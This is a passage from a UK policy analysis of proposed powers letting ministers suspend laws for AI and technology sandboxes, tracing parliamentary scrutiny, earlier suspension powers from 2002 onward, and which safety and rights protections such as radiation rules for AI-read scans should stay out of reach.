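The Bill became law on 21 July 2025, according to Westminster Brief's *Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025*. The Act keeps the broad powers over products and measurement, along with the duty to consult and the additional votes. The committee had asked Parliament to remove six clauses, and all six survived in some form. It did win real improvements while Parliament could still amend the Bill, but nobody will be able to amend the regulations that ministers make under the Act in the same way.

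### Automated decisions and an AI bill

In the product case, the DPRRC never claimed that ministers would make products less safe. It came closer to such a claim in February 2024, in its *10th Report of Session 2023–24* (2024), which examined the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill.

Data protection law at that time prohibited some decisions made by a computer alone, such as refusing a loan, if they had legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Bill narrowed the prohibition and relied more on safeguards. People would have the right to be informed about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. But the Bill also let ministers "vary" these safeguards by regulations.

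DSIT, the department that later proposed the AI Growth Lab, said that ministers could not weaken the protection because they had no power to remove a safeguard. The DPRRC disagreed. Ministers could limit a safeguard to certain decisions or circumstances, so that, for instance, only people refused large loans could ask for a human to review the decision. All four safeguards would still be in the law, but many people would have lost one of them. The committee recommended an explicit condition that ministers could use the power only if they did not reduce the protection, and it wanted the same condition for automated decisions in law enforcement.

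The committee also wanted Parliament to remove two powers to change when organisations may lawfully use personal data. DSIT had defended the powers by arguing that the new law might cause unforeseen problems. The committee replied that this is true of almost any new law, and that the government should make sure legislation works without relying on powers to correct it later. It would be hard to run statutory sandboxes on this principle, because their main purpose is to deal with situations that Parliament did not foresee.

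Another dispute concerned firms that check people's identity online. DSIT wanted to write the rules for a register of these firms without any parliamentary procedure, partly because it might need to change them quickly. It also argued that the register's fees did not need parliamentary scrutiny because joining was voluntary. The DPRRC replied that the rules had legal consequences whatever they were called, that most firms would probably have to register in practice, and that regulations can take effect immediately and be voted on afterwards. The government could easily make the same arguments about sandbox licences, which firms also apply for voluntarily. The argument about voluntariness would be weaker there, because trials could affect patients or pedestrians who have not volunteered.

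The Bill was lost when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election.

The DPRRC had already come across AI sandboxes. In November 2023 Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, a private member's bill that would have created an AI Authority with 11 functions and 14 principles to follow. The Authority would have had to set up sandboxes with other regulators. The DPRRC found that ministers could use regulations to rewrite the functions, the principles and the definition of a sandbox, and could also abolish the Authority. It drew the House's attention to these powers but did not ask for them to be removed.

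Lord Holmes wanted a new body to oversee AI, so he was unlikely to be planning to dismantle protections. His definition of a sandbox required tests to be small in scale, but a later minister with other views could have deleted that requirement without a new Act. This risk is why the committee looks past the intentions of whoever wrote a bill. It applies the same standards to private members' bills as to the government's own.

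### The shortage of parliamentary time

Chris Carr thinks that the DPRRC does harm. Writing for Long Finance, he hopes that the permanence power will turn out to be "the mother of all Henry VIII powers", because governments have very little time to pass Acts and useful but minor changes keep losing out to higher priorities. Privately owned e-scooters, for example, remain illegal on public roads and pavements, years after the transport department proposed a bill to deal with them. The police either prosecute riders or ignore the offence. Pavement robots are in much the same position, and a committee that insists on an Act for every important change may in practice be choosing to have the police ignore offences.

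Carr also argues that the DPRRC's criticism made the 2025 Act less flexible and less useful, so the government will need another Act sooner. He gives no example, and the concessions make the claim hard to believe. Ministers have to consult people of their own choosing and win a few more votes, which they would almost certainly win. They wanted to make the repeals that were moved into the Bill. The exclusion of some aviation products narrowed the power, but the department said it had no need to regulate them this way. If the Act proves inadequate, these changes are unlikely to be the main cause.

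The shortage of time is a much better argument, and the committees have only a partial answer to it. The DPRRC is right that regulations can be both quick and subject to a vote, but this doesn't help when the committee thinks the matter belongs in an Act. A possible compromise comes from the Constitution Committee, which says the government should use an existing enhanced procedure, not invent a new one, when regulations need closer scrutiny. Under such procedures, ministers publish a draft, parliamentary committees comment on it, and ministers can revise the text before the final vote. This would take months, which is slower than DSIT would like but much faster than waiting for a bill on e-scooters.

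Kingman and Vadera argue that nobody controls the cost of regulation. Ministers face constant pressure to add rules, while businesses, consumers and public services bear the costs, which do not appear in any department's budget. They cite survey figures showing that the smallest firms spend about eighteen times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized firms. They want the government to measure the full cost of regulation and, at a minimum, keep it from rising above its July 2024 level for the rest of this Parliament.

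In a related complaint, the Commons Public Accounts Committee found that the Treasury and the business department lacked a "robust plan" to reduce the cost of regulation to businesses, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026).

These are good reasons to remove bad rules, but they less clearly support giving ministers wide powers. Ministers who can easily make regulations can add rules as well as remove them, as the 2025 Act allows them to do with product requirements and criminal offences. If rules pile up because nobody examines them properly, weaker scrutiny seems a strange remedy. A sandbox power, however, mostly removes requirements, so someone worried about the cost of regulation could reasonably support it and still want the DPRRC to be strict about everything else.

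### Procedure or protection

Most of the committees' objections are about procedure. The DPRRC complained in 2024 that the product powers gave ministers "maximum flexibility" over the direction of the law, and it objected equally to ministers deciding alone to align more closely with EU rules or to diverge from them. It does not follow that products would become more dangerous, since a minister could have used the same power to ban a hazardous toy within weeks.

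The committees also examine what a power permits and do not measure how ministers later use it. They have not shown that skeleton Acts lead to more injuries or weaker rights, which would be difficult to prove. Of the four tests for an erosion of protection, their criticism is most relevant to the one about lasting changes without proper scrutiny. It is much less relevant to whether a licence has a capable enforcer or whether an injured pedestrian can get compensation.

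Still, the procedural complaint is stronger here than it was against the product bill, because ministers would use a sandbox power mainly to relax requirements. Firms that want a rule lifted would be well placed to ask, while the people the rule protects may not know that a trial is planned. Those people's objections could reach ministers before the change mainly through consultation and a proper chance to amend the text. Poor procedure is therefore more likely to weaken protection here, even if no minister intends it.

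Putting the condition that the DPRRC recommended for automated decisions into a sandbox Act would supply the strict threshold that the government's plans lack. The X-ray regulations could probably meet that condition if the software performed well and radiologists reread enough of the images. It might be harder to meet for pavement robots, since a blind pedestrian is bound to be safer on a pavement without them. Ministers would also be judging their own compliance, and a court would normally review whether their judgement was reasonable, which is an easier test to pass than whether it was right.

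## How have earlier British powers to suspend the law fared?

Since 2002 British governments have sought at least five powers to suspend or rewrite laws, some for trials and others to cut the cost of regulation. Parliament granted three, and ministers dropped the other two after heavy criticism.

| Power | What ministers could change | Minister's test | Time limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
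| Education Act 2002 | Education law, for schools, colleges and councils that applied | The project might raise standards and was unlikely to harm children with special educational needs | Three years, with one extension of up to three more | In force; 32 orders by July 2010 |
| Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006 | Almost any legislation that imposes a burden | Six conditions, including no loss of "necessary protection" | None | In force; fewer than 40 orders by July 2022 |
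| Draft Deregulation Bill 2013 | Legislation "no longer of practical use" | The minister's own view that a law was obsolete | Not meant for trials | Dropped before the final bill |
| Children and Social Work Bill 2016–17 | Councils' duties in children's social care | Better outcomes, or the same ones more efficiently | Three years, with one extension of up to three more | Defeated, restored, then withdrawn |
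| Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 | Listed laws on the systems behind financial markets | The sandbox would help to test new technology or practices | Five years for the first sandbox | In force; one sandbox open |

### Schools that could skip education law

The oldest of the five powers, section 2 of the *Education Act 2002*, looks the most like an AI sandbox. It lets the Education Secretary exempt an English school, college or council from education law to try out an idea. Welsh ministers have the same power, but it came into force in Wales only in February 2015, according to the Welsh Government's *Power to innovate* (2018).

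A school has to apply for an exemption, and ministers cannot impose one. The power is a Henry VIII power, since it covers Acts as well as regulations, but it applies only to education legislation. As the teachers' magazine Tes reported in *We don't want your freedom* (2002), schools could not use it to avoid employment law or health and safety rules. Ministers also said they would not let schools opt out of inspections or national tests, or charge fees. Section 2 does not include these last limits, so they depended on ministers keeping their word.

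The main test is easy to meet. The minister must consider a project's likely effect on all the pupils involved and their need for a balanced curriculum, but then needs only to think that the project "may" contribute to raising standards. The safeguard for children with special educational needs is much firmer, because the minister must refuse any exemption that seems likely to harm their education, however promising the project is for everyone else.

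An exemption lasts for up to three years. Ministers can extend it once, by up to three more years, and can end it at any time. The *Education Act 2002 Explanatory Notes* say that a government wanting to make a successful experiment permanent would need either a new bill or an order under the Regulatory Reform Act 2001, which let ministers amend Acts to reduce burdens after close scrutiny by committees. Orders under the 2001 Act could not change a provision that had been substantially amended in the previous two years, but the 2002 Act made this route slightly easier by not counting a temporary exemption as such an amendment.

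Scrutiny of each exemption was light. Section 210 of the *Education Act 2002* puts exemption orders under the negative procedure. Applicants must consult the people affected. The minister decides whether to consult the Chief Inspector of schools, and must send Parliament an annual report on the orders.

Schools mostly used the power for small things. According to Hansard (2003), the first applicant was Langley Junior School, which wanted to change its hours to fit in extra lessons and teachers' planning. The Department for Education's *Powers to Facilitate Innovation Annual Report* (2011) records 32 orders affecting 639 schools between 2002 and July 2010. Two orders made in the same year covered 340 of those schools. The only order in 2009–10 let Bolton council offer discounts on primary school meals, although the law required it to charge everyone the same price for the same food.

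Others were similar. Monkseaton Community High School, which worked with Microsoft and the Open University, wanted to let its governors meet online, but the rules in 2006 required them to attend in person. An old rule was getting in the way of new technology, and it is hard to see who lost any protection when ministers relaxed it.

Two orders in 2007 came closer to relaxing a protective rule. They let special schools in Lewisham and Portsmouth admit children for short periods without a statement of special educational needs, the formal document that set out the help a child needed. The Department for Children, Schools and Families (2009) expected this to improve behaviour and reduce permanent exclusions. But requiring a statement arguably protected children from being sent out of mainstream schools without a full assessment, and the department did not discuss that risk in its description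 of the orders.

The Department for Children, Schools and Families' *Powers to Facilitate Innovation Annual Report* (2008) records that on 20 July 2006 ministers let two Leeds schools change their hours without giving parents the usual three months' notice. The National Union of Teachers then wrote to say that staff had apparently not been properly consulted. Officials could not settle the matter because the schools had closed for the summer, so ministers revoked the order on 2 August. The power to stop an exemption worked well, but it depended on staff having a union to write to ministers. People affected by a sandbox for pavement robots may have no organisation to complain on their behalf.

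The annual reports were of limited use because they explain what each order was meant to achieve but contain hardly any results. The Act required only a report on the orders made. The report on the school year that ended in July 2006 reached Parliament a year and a half later, in January 2008.

The Department for Education reported that applicants "often discover that the necessary freedoms and flexibilities already exist". It presented this as a benefit of the power, because schools had looked properly at the rules for the first time. The finding is also a reason to think that many firms asking for an AI waiver would need only advice.

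Section 2 of the *Education Act 2002* originally contained a sunset clause that stopped ministers from making new exemptions after four years, when, according to the explanatory notes, a review was expected. The four years ended at the start of October 2006. Parliament removed the limit through the Education and Inspections Act, which became law on 8 November, so ministers could not make new exemptions for at least five weeks. The *Education and Inspections Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* describe the removal in two sentences and mention no evaluation. Parliament seems to have kept the power without much evidence of whether it had worked.

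### A bill to rewrite almost any Act

The Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006 was much more ambitious. It grew out of the Regulatory Reform Act 2001, under which ministers had made 27 orders by the end of July 2005. One replaced fire safety rules scattered across some 50 Acts with a single regime. The government's review found that the 2001 Act's safeguards had worked well but its process was slow, complicated and less productive than ministers had hoped (Stokes, *Legislative and Regulatory Reform Bill* (2006)).

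Ministers consulted on a moderate extension of the 2001 power, but the bill they introduced in January 2006 went much further. Clause 1 let a minister make any provision for "reforming legislation". Orders no longer had to reduce a burden, and ministers could propose the parliamentary procedure for them. Campaigners called the bill the "Abolition of Parliament Bill". Stokes, who was briefing members of the Welsh Assembly, records that the Cabinet Office conceded an order could technically abolish the Assembly, though only with the Assembly's consent.

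Under the bill, the minister had to consider five conditions satisfied, including the one about necessary protection. Critics thought the conditions far too weak for such a broad power, and the Commons Regulatory Reform Committee said that the increased powers dwarfed the safeguards. Jim Murphy, the minister in charge, replied that fears for trial by jury or Magna Carta were far-fetched, and the government promised not to use the power for highly political measures.

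That undertaking was not in the bill, and MPs did not want to rely on it. The Commons Public Administration Committee, which supported the bill's aim, warned that "it is all too easy for absolute undertakings to be broken". An undertaking is broken first in exceptional circumstances, then in merely unusual ones, and finally somebody decides that it is out of date. The Procedure Committee likewise insisted on judging the bill by its text. The government still got the bill through its Commons committee stage with this part unchanged.

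Ministers conceded changes to the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Bill on 4 May 2006. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government Amends Legislative and Regulatory Reform Bill* (2006), their amendments limited the main power to reducing burdens, such as costs and obstacles to productivity. They also gave a committee in each House a veto and extended the time for choosing a procedure from 21 to 30 days. The final Act added a sixth condition, that an order must not be constitutionally significant. It left out a separate power, which ministers were still proposing in May, to carry out recommendations of the Law Commissions, the independent bodies that review the law.

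Under the 2006 Act, an order cannot impose or change a tax, authorise forcible entry, create an offence punishable by more than two years in prison, or amend the Human Rights Act 1998. It also cannot amend the part of the 2006 Act that contains the power and its safeguards, so a minister cannot use one order to loosen the limits on later orders.

### The "necessary protection" test

Section 3 of the *Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006* forbids a minister to change the law under the Act "unless he considers" that these conditions, where relevant, are satisfied:

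1. Guidance or some other non-legislative means could not achieve the aim satisfactorily.
2. The effect of the change is "proportionate to the policy objective".
3. Taken as a whole, the change "strikes a fair balance" between the public interest and the interests of anyone it harms.
4. It "does not remove any necessary protection".
5. It does not stop people from exercising a right or freedom that they "might reasonably expect to continue to exercise".
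6. It "is not of constitutional significance".

The fourth condition matters most for safety. The Act does not define it, but the *Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* say that protection can be economic, or can concern health and safety, civil liberties, the environment or national heritage. They add that people may no longer need a protection that once seemed necessary. The test therefore lets ministers remove a safety rule if they conclude that it has become pointless, or if they replace it with something adequate.

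A minister who wanted to lift the rule that a registered professional must answer for each X-ray would have to decide what the rule protects patients from. If it protects them only from misread scans, accurate software and a rereading of some images might be enough. If it also ensures that somebody is responsible when a scan is misread, accuracy alone would not satisfy the test, and the minister would have to assign that responsibility to another person or body.

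The word "necessary" leaves ministers some discretion. The DPRRC recommended a stricter condition for automated decisions, under which ministers could not reduce the protection at all. The minister also judges whether the conditions are met, but the 2006 Act makes it harder to do so carelessly, because the minister must consult beforehand and give Parliament a document explaining why each condition is met.

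The committees can then act on what they read. Tom West of the Hansard Society, in *'Brexit Freedoms' Bill* (2022), describes three possible procedures. Two are versions of the negative and affirmative procedures. The third, an enhanced procedure now called super-affirmative, gives the committees up to 60 days to suggest changes, which the minister must consider. A committee in either House can move an order to a stricter procedure or block it, and only a vote of that House can overrule the committee. This partly solves the problem of voting on a text that nobody can amend.

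### Why ministers rarely use the 2006 Act

By July 2022 ministers had laid fewer than 40 of these legislative reform orders. West points out that Parliament normally receives more ordinary instruments than that every month. UK Parliament's *Legislative Reform Order All work packages* lists seven orders between 2018 and 2025, on subjects such as radio licences and the regulation of social housing. Ministers made six of them, the latest in September 2025 (UK Parliament, *Legislative Reform Order Instrument made (signed into law)*). The government dropped the seventh, on a horserace betting levy, in 2018 after both committees criticised it.

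The procedure is a more likely cause of these low numbers than the necessary protection test. The 2001 Act had a version of the same test, yet ministers made about six orders a year under it and fewer than three a year under its replacement, which was supposed to be easier to use. According to government guidance from 2016, which West cites, an order takes 10 to 14 months from the start of consultation and can need about as much work as a bill. A government assessment in 2014 found that departments might find it simpler to use a bill if a suitable one was available, but it still judged most of the orders successful.

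The existing order-making power somewhat weakens the case for a new sandbox power. It covers Acts of any age, and the explanatory notes say that an obstacle to innovation can count as a burden if it holds back productivity. Ministers could therefore probably already use an order to relax the 1835 ban on driving on the footpath, provided that they satisfied the six conditions and the two committees. They might reasonably object that a year is too long to wait, or that the Act does not suit a licensed trial. The notes say that an order can replace one regime with a lighter one but cannot set up an entirely new one, and a licensing scheme for robots might count as entirely new. Ministers defending the Regulating for Growth Bill should be ready to explain which of these problems it solves.

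### Clearing away dead law

The draft Deregulation Bill of 2013 had a narrower aim, which was to let ministers scrap legislation by order if they considered it "no longer of practical use". A joint committee of MPs and peers examined the draft and reported on 19 December 2013. According to UK Parliament's *Remove Ministers' power to act alone to scrap legislation from Deregulation Bill* (2013), the committee found the power "too wide" and its safeguards inadequate. It preferred an annual repeals bill from the Law Commissions.

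The UK government gave up the power, though it said in its response that it still thought the power would be useful. The power was not meant for trials, and it is the weakest of the five precedents for a sandbox. But the committee objected to it even though ministers wanted to use it only on laws that supposedly had no effect. A sandbox power would suspend laws that still have an effect, since otherwise nobody would need to suspend them.

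Putting a change in a bill may not guarantee scrutiny. The draft had also contained a schedule of obsolete laws, which ministers turned into a list of direct repeals. In the *Deregulation Bill Debate* of July 2014, published by Parallel Parliament, Lord Sharkey, a Liberal Democrat peer, said that the schedule repealed parts of 28 Acts, some 119 clauses in all, ranging from an 1847 Act on town policing to a 1977 Act on nuclear finance. He doubted that anyone would examine them closely.

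By the *Deregulation Bill Debate* of February 2015, the list had grown to 92 items, and the government was adding three more that day. Lord Sharkey complained that neither House had discussed any of them substantively or would do so. Peers had not seen the evidence that the laws were obsolete. They could have tabled an amendment to save any of them, which they could not have done with an order. But a long schedule late in a bill's passage can get less attention than a single controversial order under the 2006 Act. If the Regulating for Growth Bill lists the laws that ministers may suspend, a short list with reasons will be better than a long one.

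### Children's social care

The Children and Social Work Bill, introduced in the Lords in May 2016, is the clearest case of Parliament refusing a power to run trials. If an English council asked, the Bill would have let the Education Secretary exempt it from duties in children's social care law, or modify them. These include duties on the care of children who cannot live with their parents. An exemption could have lasted three years, with an extension of up to three more. The design closely resembled the schools power of 2002.

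The exemptions were meant to test different ways of working that might produce better outcomes, or the same outcomes more efficiently. Ministers argued that detailed rules about process took up social workers' time and that councils could find better methods if the law let them. Opponents objected to the efficiency aim because councils were short of money and could use an exemption to cut costs while calling it an experiment. They also pointed out that Parliament had often created these duties after serious failures, and that children in an exempt council's area would lose rights that children in the next town still had.

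The House of Lords voted by 245 to 213 in November 2016 to remove the power. The government put it back in the Commons in January 2017 with more safeguards, and ministers said it could not be used to suspend councils' core duties to protect children. By then a coalition of charities, social workers and academics was campaigning against the power. Eileen Munro, whose review of child protection had inspired much of the argument for giving social workers more freedom, decided that the power was more dangerous than useful. In March the government agreed to withdraw it, and the bill became law the next month without it.

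This power failed although the schools power had passed easily, and the main difference between them was the law at stake. They had similar time limits and tests, and both depended on an application from the body that wanted the exemption. Some pupils lose a little teaching time if a school's experiment with its hours goes badly, but if a council stops visiting or reviewing a child who is at risk, the harm may be severe and nobody outside the family may notice it for months. The children could not have refused to take part, and few would have been able to complain.

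The restored version also came too late to win people over. The argument might have gone differently if the first draft had clearly listed the duties that could not be suspended, though many opponents thought no council should be able to opt out of children's legal rights at all.

### The Digital Securities Sandbox

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 contains the power most like the one ministers now want. It lets the Treasury set up sandboxes for financial market infrastructure, the systems that trade, record and settle shares and bonds. Much of the relevant law is designed for different institutions doing different parts of this work and keeping conventional records, so it does not suit firms that want to issue and settle a bond on a shared digital ledger, perhaps within a single company.

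The Treasury can make regulations that disapply or modify legislation for such a sandbox, but only the kinds of legislation listed in the Act. These include the rules on central securities depositories, which hold the definitive record of who owns which securities. Under the Act, the Treasury must report to Parliament on how a sandbox went, and it can make successful changes permanent through further regulations.

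So far the Treasury has used this power for the Digital Securities Sandbox. The regulations took effect in January 2024 under the negative procedure. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run the sandbox, which is due to last five years, and began taking applications in September 2024. Firms move through stages, starting with tests that involve no live business. Once the regulators let them deal in real securities, limits apply to the amount. A failure should therefore be too small to disturb the wider market, and a firm has to show that its system works before it can grow.

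Ministers could borrow much from this scheme. Parliament can see from the Act roughly which laws are at stake, the regulators already supervise the industry, and the limits rise only with experience. But the Treasury was dealing with a single industry whose laws it knew well, and the people at risk are mostly professional investors who choose to buy the securities and stand to lose money. Pedestrians do not choose to share the pavement with a robot, and limiting the number of robots would not help a person who is hit by one.

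The sandbox is also too new to provide much evidence. It is due to run until January 2029, and the hardest decision, whether to change the law for everyone, may come near that date.

### Which safeguards became law

Parliament put its broadest safeguard, the necessary protection test, in a 2006 Act that ministers use for lasting reforms. The two trial powers now in force rely mostly on narrower limits. The schools power covers only education law, and its exemptions can last no longer than six years. The finance power applies only to listed kinds of law in one industry. A sandbox power for the whole economy would not be confined to one field, so it would need something like the necessary protection test more than they do.

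Safeguards written into an Act have proved more reliable than ministers' promises. The committees got their veto in 2006 because MPs refused to accept an undertaking instead. But Parliament removed the four-year limit on the schools power from the Act almost as soon as it began to have an effect. The limits on each exemption have lasted longer, perhaps because removing them would have been harder to justify.

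Stronger scrutiny seems to have led ministers to use these powers less, although the numbers are small. An order under the 2006 Act is slow to make, and ministers make few of them. If ministers want sandboxes within months, they will be tempted to avoid that procedure, as the Treasury did in 2023. A reasonable compromise might be to require a quick affirmative vote for a short trial and the full super-affirmative procedure before a change becomes permanent, when speed matters less and there should be evidence to examine.

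The record of the powers that passed is fairly reassuring. There is little sign that ministers abused them, and the Leeds order shows that they could correct a mistake quickly. But the record gives almost no evidence about a broad power with weak safeguards, because Parliament has tended to refuse such powers or narrow them before passing them. It also gives little evidence about physical danger. Ministers have used burden-cutting orders on safety law, including fire safety and the private keeping of dangerous wild animals, but those were general reforms, not trials with chosen firms. No waiver under the two trial powers appears to have exposed the public to a new machine or let software replace a clinician.

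The Bill could start with a short list of laws, perhaps the pavement ban and the radiation rules, and let ministers ask Parliament to add to it when they had a specific trial in mind. This would be slower than a general power, so ministers would probably dislike it, but Parliament would know which protections it was putting at risk.

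## Which protections would be out of reach?

DSIT promised in 2025 that legislation would put some laws beyond the reach of any sandbox, but ministers have since been less specific about these limits.

### How the promise has changed

DSIT's call for evidence listed five things it intended to put behind red lines: consumer protections, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property rights. Later, in question 15, DSIT asked the public which laws ministers should never be able to modify. Its examples included human rights, consumer rights and redress mechanisms, workers' protection and intellectual property rights, but not safety.

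The omission of safety may have been an accident, since the examples follow the words "such as" and are not a complete list. But it may have affected the answers. Which? (2025), a consumer organisation known for testing products, welcomed the inclusion of human rights and consumer rights and asked DSIT to add data protection, privacy and protection against discrimination. It did not ask for safety. Given its work, it presumably cares about safety, so it may have assumed that the list already covered it.

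The question differed from the earlier list in two other ways. It replaced "consumer protections" with "consumer rights and redress mechanisms", which is probably a narrower category. Shoppers can use consumer rights themselves, for example to demand a refund, but consumer protection also includes rules that regulators enforce before a product reaches the shops. The question covered only changes "during a pilot", so it left open whether the same laws could be permanently changed afterwards.

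By May 2026 the government was naming fewer protections. In the UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), ministers promised "strict safeguards, including protections for consumers, workers and human rights". They named neither safety nor intellectual property as a limit on the sandbox powers, and they did not mention red lines. Safety appears in the passage on regulators' duty to promote growth, which is not supposed to undermine their core objectives "on safety or the environment". The government also wrote that the Bill "is not about deregulation" and that sandboxes would have safeguards so that regulatory protections "are not undermined".

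In its July pamphlet for businesses, the UK government named no protected laws. Its safeguards begin with "maintaining standards and protections", which could mean keeping every existing rule or keeping people roughly as safe by other means. The wording was also not very careful, as the web page describes tests in "a controlled environment" while the PDF has "a safe set‑up".

This does not prove that ministers have dropped the red line on safety, because the later documents are short and officials wrote them for people who were unlikely to ask about drafting. But anyone who wants to hold the government to the promise has to rely on one sentence from 2025.

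### A question in the House of Lords

On 26 March 2026 Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra to confirm that safety obligations would be among the red lines "that can never be modified in the sandbox". According to Hansard (2026), he complained that the government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and had been shifting its language from safety to growth. He also asked why, if safety was protected, the government was so reluctant to put safety duties into an AI bill.

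Baroness Lloyd replied that the powers to modify law would operate with robust safeguards to protect fundamental rights and safety. She said the Lab's design had to balance rapid reform against public trust and high regulatory standards. She did not say whether safety obligations would be a red line, and did not answer the question about an AI bill.

Her reply follows two sentences of DSIT's call for evidence almost word for word. In the next few sentences of that document, DSIT promises the red lines and lists safety provisions among them. If she had continued, she would have given Earl Russell the confirmation he wanted. A short oral answer is weak evidence that policy has changed, because ministers often work from a prepared brief. Still, he had asked about this exact point, and she could easily have said yes if the policy was settled.

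A red line stops a minister from lifting a duty, whereas a safeguard here is usually a condition that applies after the minister has lifted it. Baroness Lloyd's answer is therefore compatible with suspending a safety law, provided the firm's licence contains conditions to protect people.

### Who reads the scan?

DSIT's radiology example is hard to reconcile with a strict red line on safety. The rule that a registered professional must read each scan is part of the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, which are meant to protect patients from unnecessary radiation. The regulations also require a trained professional to justify every X-ray or CT scan by deciding that the expected benefit outweighs the risk. According to DSIT, they define three legally accountable roles that registered professionals must fill.

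A waiver for a trial of software that reads chest X-rays could be narrow, because the trial needs relief only from the duty to have a professional interpret the image. But DSIT also writes that AI cannot legally act as a "practitioner or operator", and the practitioner is the person who justifies the exposure. Regulations that let software act as the practitioner would let it decide who receives radiation, a much bigger change than letting it read the image afterwards.

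Under a narrow waiver, a patient's position would change roughly as follows.

| What the patient has now | After the waiver | What a licence could require instead |
|---|---|---|
| A trained professional decides that the scan is worth the radiation | Kept | Nothing, because the duty remains |
| A registered professional reads the scan | Lost | Proof of accuracy on similar patients; radiologists reread a sample and every doubtful image |
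| A professional answers for that reading and can face discipline for it | Lost | A named doctor in each hospital answers for the software |
| The reader may notice a disease that nobody was looking for | Possibly lost | The firm shows which other diseases the software can find, and the hospital covers the rest |
| The right to sue for negligence | Kept, if DSIT honours its promise on redress | Insurance and full records of each reading |

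The named doctor is the weakest substitute in the table. A radiologist who reads a scan answers for one judgement about one patient, and a colleague or a court can ask her why she made it. A doctor who oversees software that reads 10,000 scans can answer for choosing and checking it, but probably can't explain why it missed a particular shadow.

The rule about who reads the scan is better seen as a safety provision than as one of the rules that "needlessly assume" a human worker, though ministers might argue otherwise. A scan benefits the patient only if somebody reads it properly. A patient whose scan is badly misread has received the radiation for nothing, which is the harm the regulations are supposed to prevent.

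However, delays in reporting scans are a safety argument for the trial. According to the King's Speech notes, nearly 750,000 imaging cases went unreported for more than four weeks over the past year, up 31 per cent. Demand for imaging is growing by about 7 per cent a year, while the government expects the radiology workforce to grow by about 3.9 per cent a year over the next five years. Every four-week delay in starting cancer treatment raises the risk of death by around 10 per cent, according to the notes.

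These figures don't quite show what a waiver would achieve. The 10 per cent applies to people with cancer whose treatment starts late, and many of the delayed scans will have been for something else. According to the notes, AI performs better than 78 to 90 per cent of radiologists, but only on "certain prediction tasks", which may not include everything that turns up on a hospital's scans. Even so, a rule that makes patients wait for weeks is not obviously safer, and a complete ban on modifying safety provisions would preserve the delays along with the human reader.

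### Naming the protected laws

The simplest way to write a red line is to name the laws it protects. Responsible AI UK (2026), a network of researchers, sent DSIT a long list that includes the Human Rights Act 1998, the Equality Act 2010, the 1988 copyright Act, freedom of information law, and the laws against money laundering and terrorist financing. The researchers would also put environmental standards out of reach, because they regard environmental harm as irreversible. They would protect the principles of data protection law but accept that ministers might streamline some of its procedures.

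Listing the protected laws lets anyone check whether a law is covered, and lets a court quash regulations that affect a listed Act without deciding how dangerous the change is. Parliament used this method in 2006 when it barred ministers from amending the Human Rights Act by legislative reform order.

Listing protected laws works better for human rights than for safety, because safety law is scattered over hundreds of Acts and regulations. Few people drawing up a list would think of section 72 of the *Highway Act 1835*, although it is one of the main legal protections for pedestrians against pavement robots. Protections also move from one law to another. Responsible AI UK lists the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 provides for the repeal of parts of that Act, and ministers can put new product rules into regulations with other names. A list that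 Parliament wrote in 2027 might protect little by 2035 unless someone kept it up to date.

Protecting a whole law can also be too strict. Responsible AI UK names the General Product Safety Regulations 2005 as well, but says it is uncertain how the idea of a "safe product" applies to AI and its supply chain. It would therefore accept trials that modify those regulations' requirements, as long as any harm would be reversible and the trial's main purpose was safety.

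The Institute for the Future of Work pointed out a different weakness in its response, *AI Growth Lab Consultation* (2025): people rely on parts of data protection law to get the information they need to use equality law. Suppose that hiring software rejects a woman who suspects that it marks down mothers. If a trial suspended the firm's duty to disclose how it had used her data, the Equality Act would still apply in full, but she might have no way to prove her case. A minister could therefore weaken a protected law without amending it. This is a good reason to accept Which?'s proposal to put data protection on the list together with discrimination.

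IFOW welcomed the red line for employment law but wanted some exceptions. It suggested that a Growth Lab could, under suitable conditions, review the rules on redundancy and redundancy consultation, because IFOW's case studies suggest that these rules discourage firms from redesigning jobs early. Trade unions might well regard the same rules as a core protection. IFOW also proposed that firms joining the Lab should give up intellectual property protection that would stop officials from examining their systems. The aim is sensible, since supervisors need to inspect the software to tell whether it works and is lawful. But it probably doesn't require a waiver, because firms apply to join and the Lab could make access a condition of the licence.

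Red lines matter a great deal if ministers can use regulations to add to the list of laws they may modify. If the Act instead set a short, closed list, every law missing from it would already be out of reach, and red lines would add little. A power meant for products that nobody has invented yet will probably let ministers extend the list.

### Protecting people instead of Acts

Parliament could define the limit by outcome, so that no sandbox regulations may leave patients, consumers or workers less protected than before. This rule would cover laws that nobody thought to list and would let ministers replace an outdated duty with a better one. The "necessary protection" test in the 2006 Act works roughly this way.

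Somebody has to judge the result, and the wording gives little guidance. Which? warned that regulators in different sectors define a vulnerable consumer differently, and that a person's vulnerability can change over time. An AI product that gives advice on both energy bills and debt could satisfy one regulator's idea of protection and fail another's. A minister who wanted the trial to go ahead could choose the easier standard.

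Responsible AI UK offers a clearer rule, that safety standards should not be relaxed where harm could be irreversible, "for example in robotics". This is easy to understand and would direct attention to the right trials, but taken literally it is very strict. It would exclude any trial of pavement robots that relaxed a safety standard, because a broken hip can be irreversible for an elderly pedestrian, and the same would apply to trials of AI that could miss a cancer.

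Yet the same response says that rules requiring a person to do a task are good candidates for trials, for instance when AI can match or exceed human performance. One way to reconcile the two positions is to let ministers change who does a task but not how safely it must be done. This would work well for some laws. If a regulation set a maximum error rate for reading scans, the minister could drop the requirement for a human reader and keep the maximum error rate. But the radiation rules, as DSIT describes them, rely on the professional to provide the standard. Without the professional, the rules don't set how accurate a reading must be, so the waiver would have to.

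### The American test of equal safety

The United States has a standard of this kind for cars. Under the U.S. Code's *General exemptions*, section 30113 of title 49, the Secretary of Transportation can temporarily exempt vehicles from a federal safety standard. The Secretary must first find that the exemption is in the public interest and consistent with the safety law. The Secretary must also find that at least one of these grounds applies:

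- **Hardship:** the standard would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
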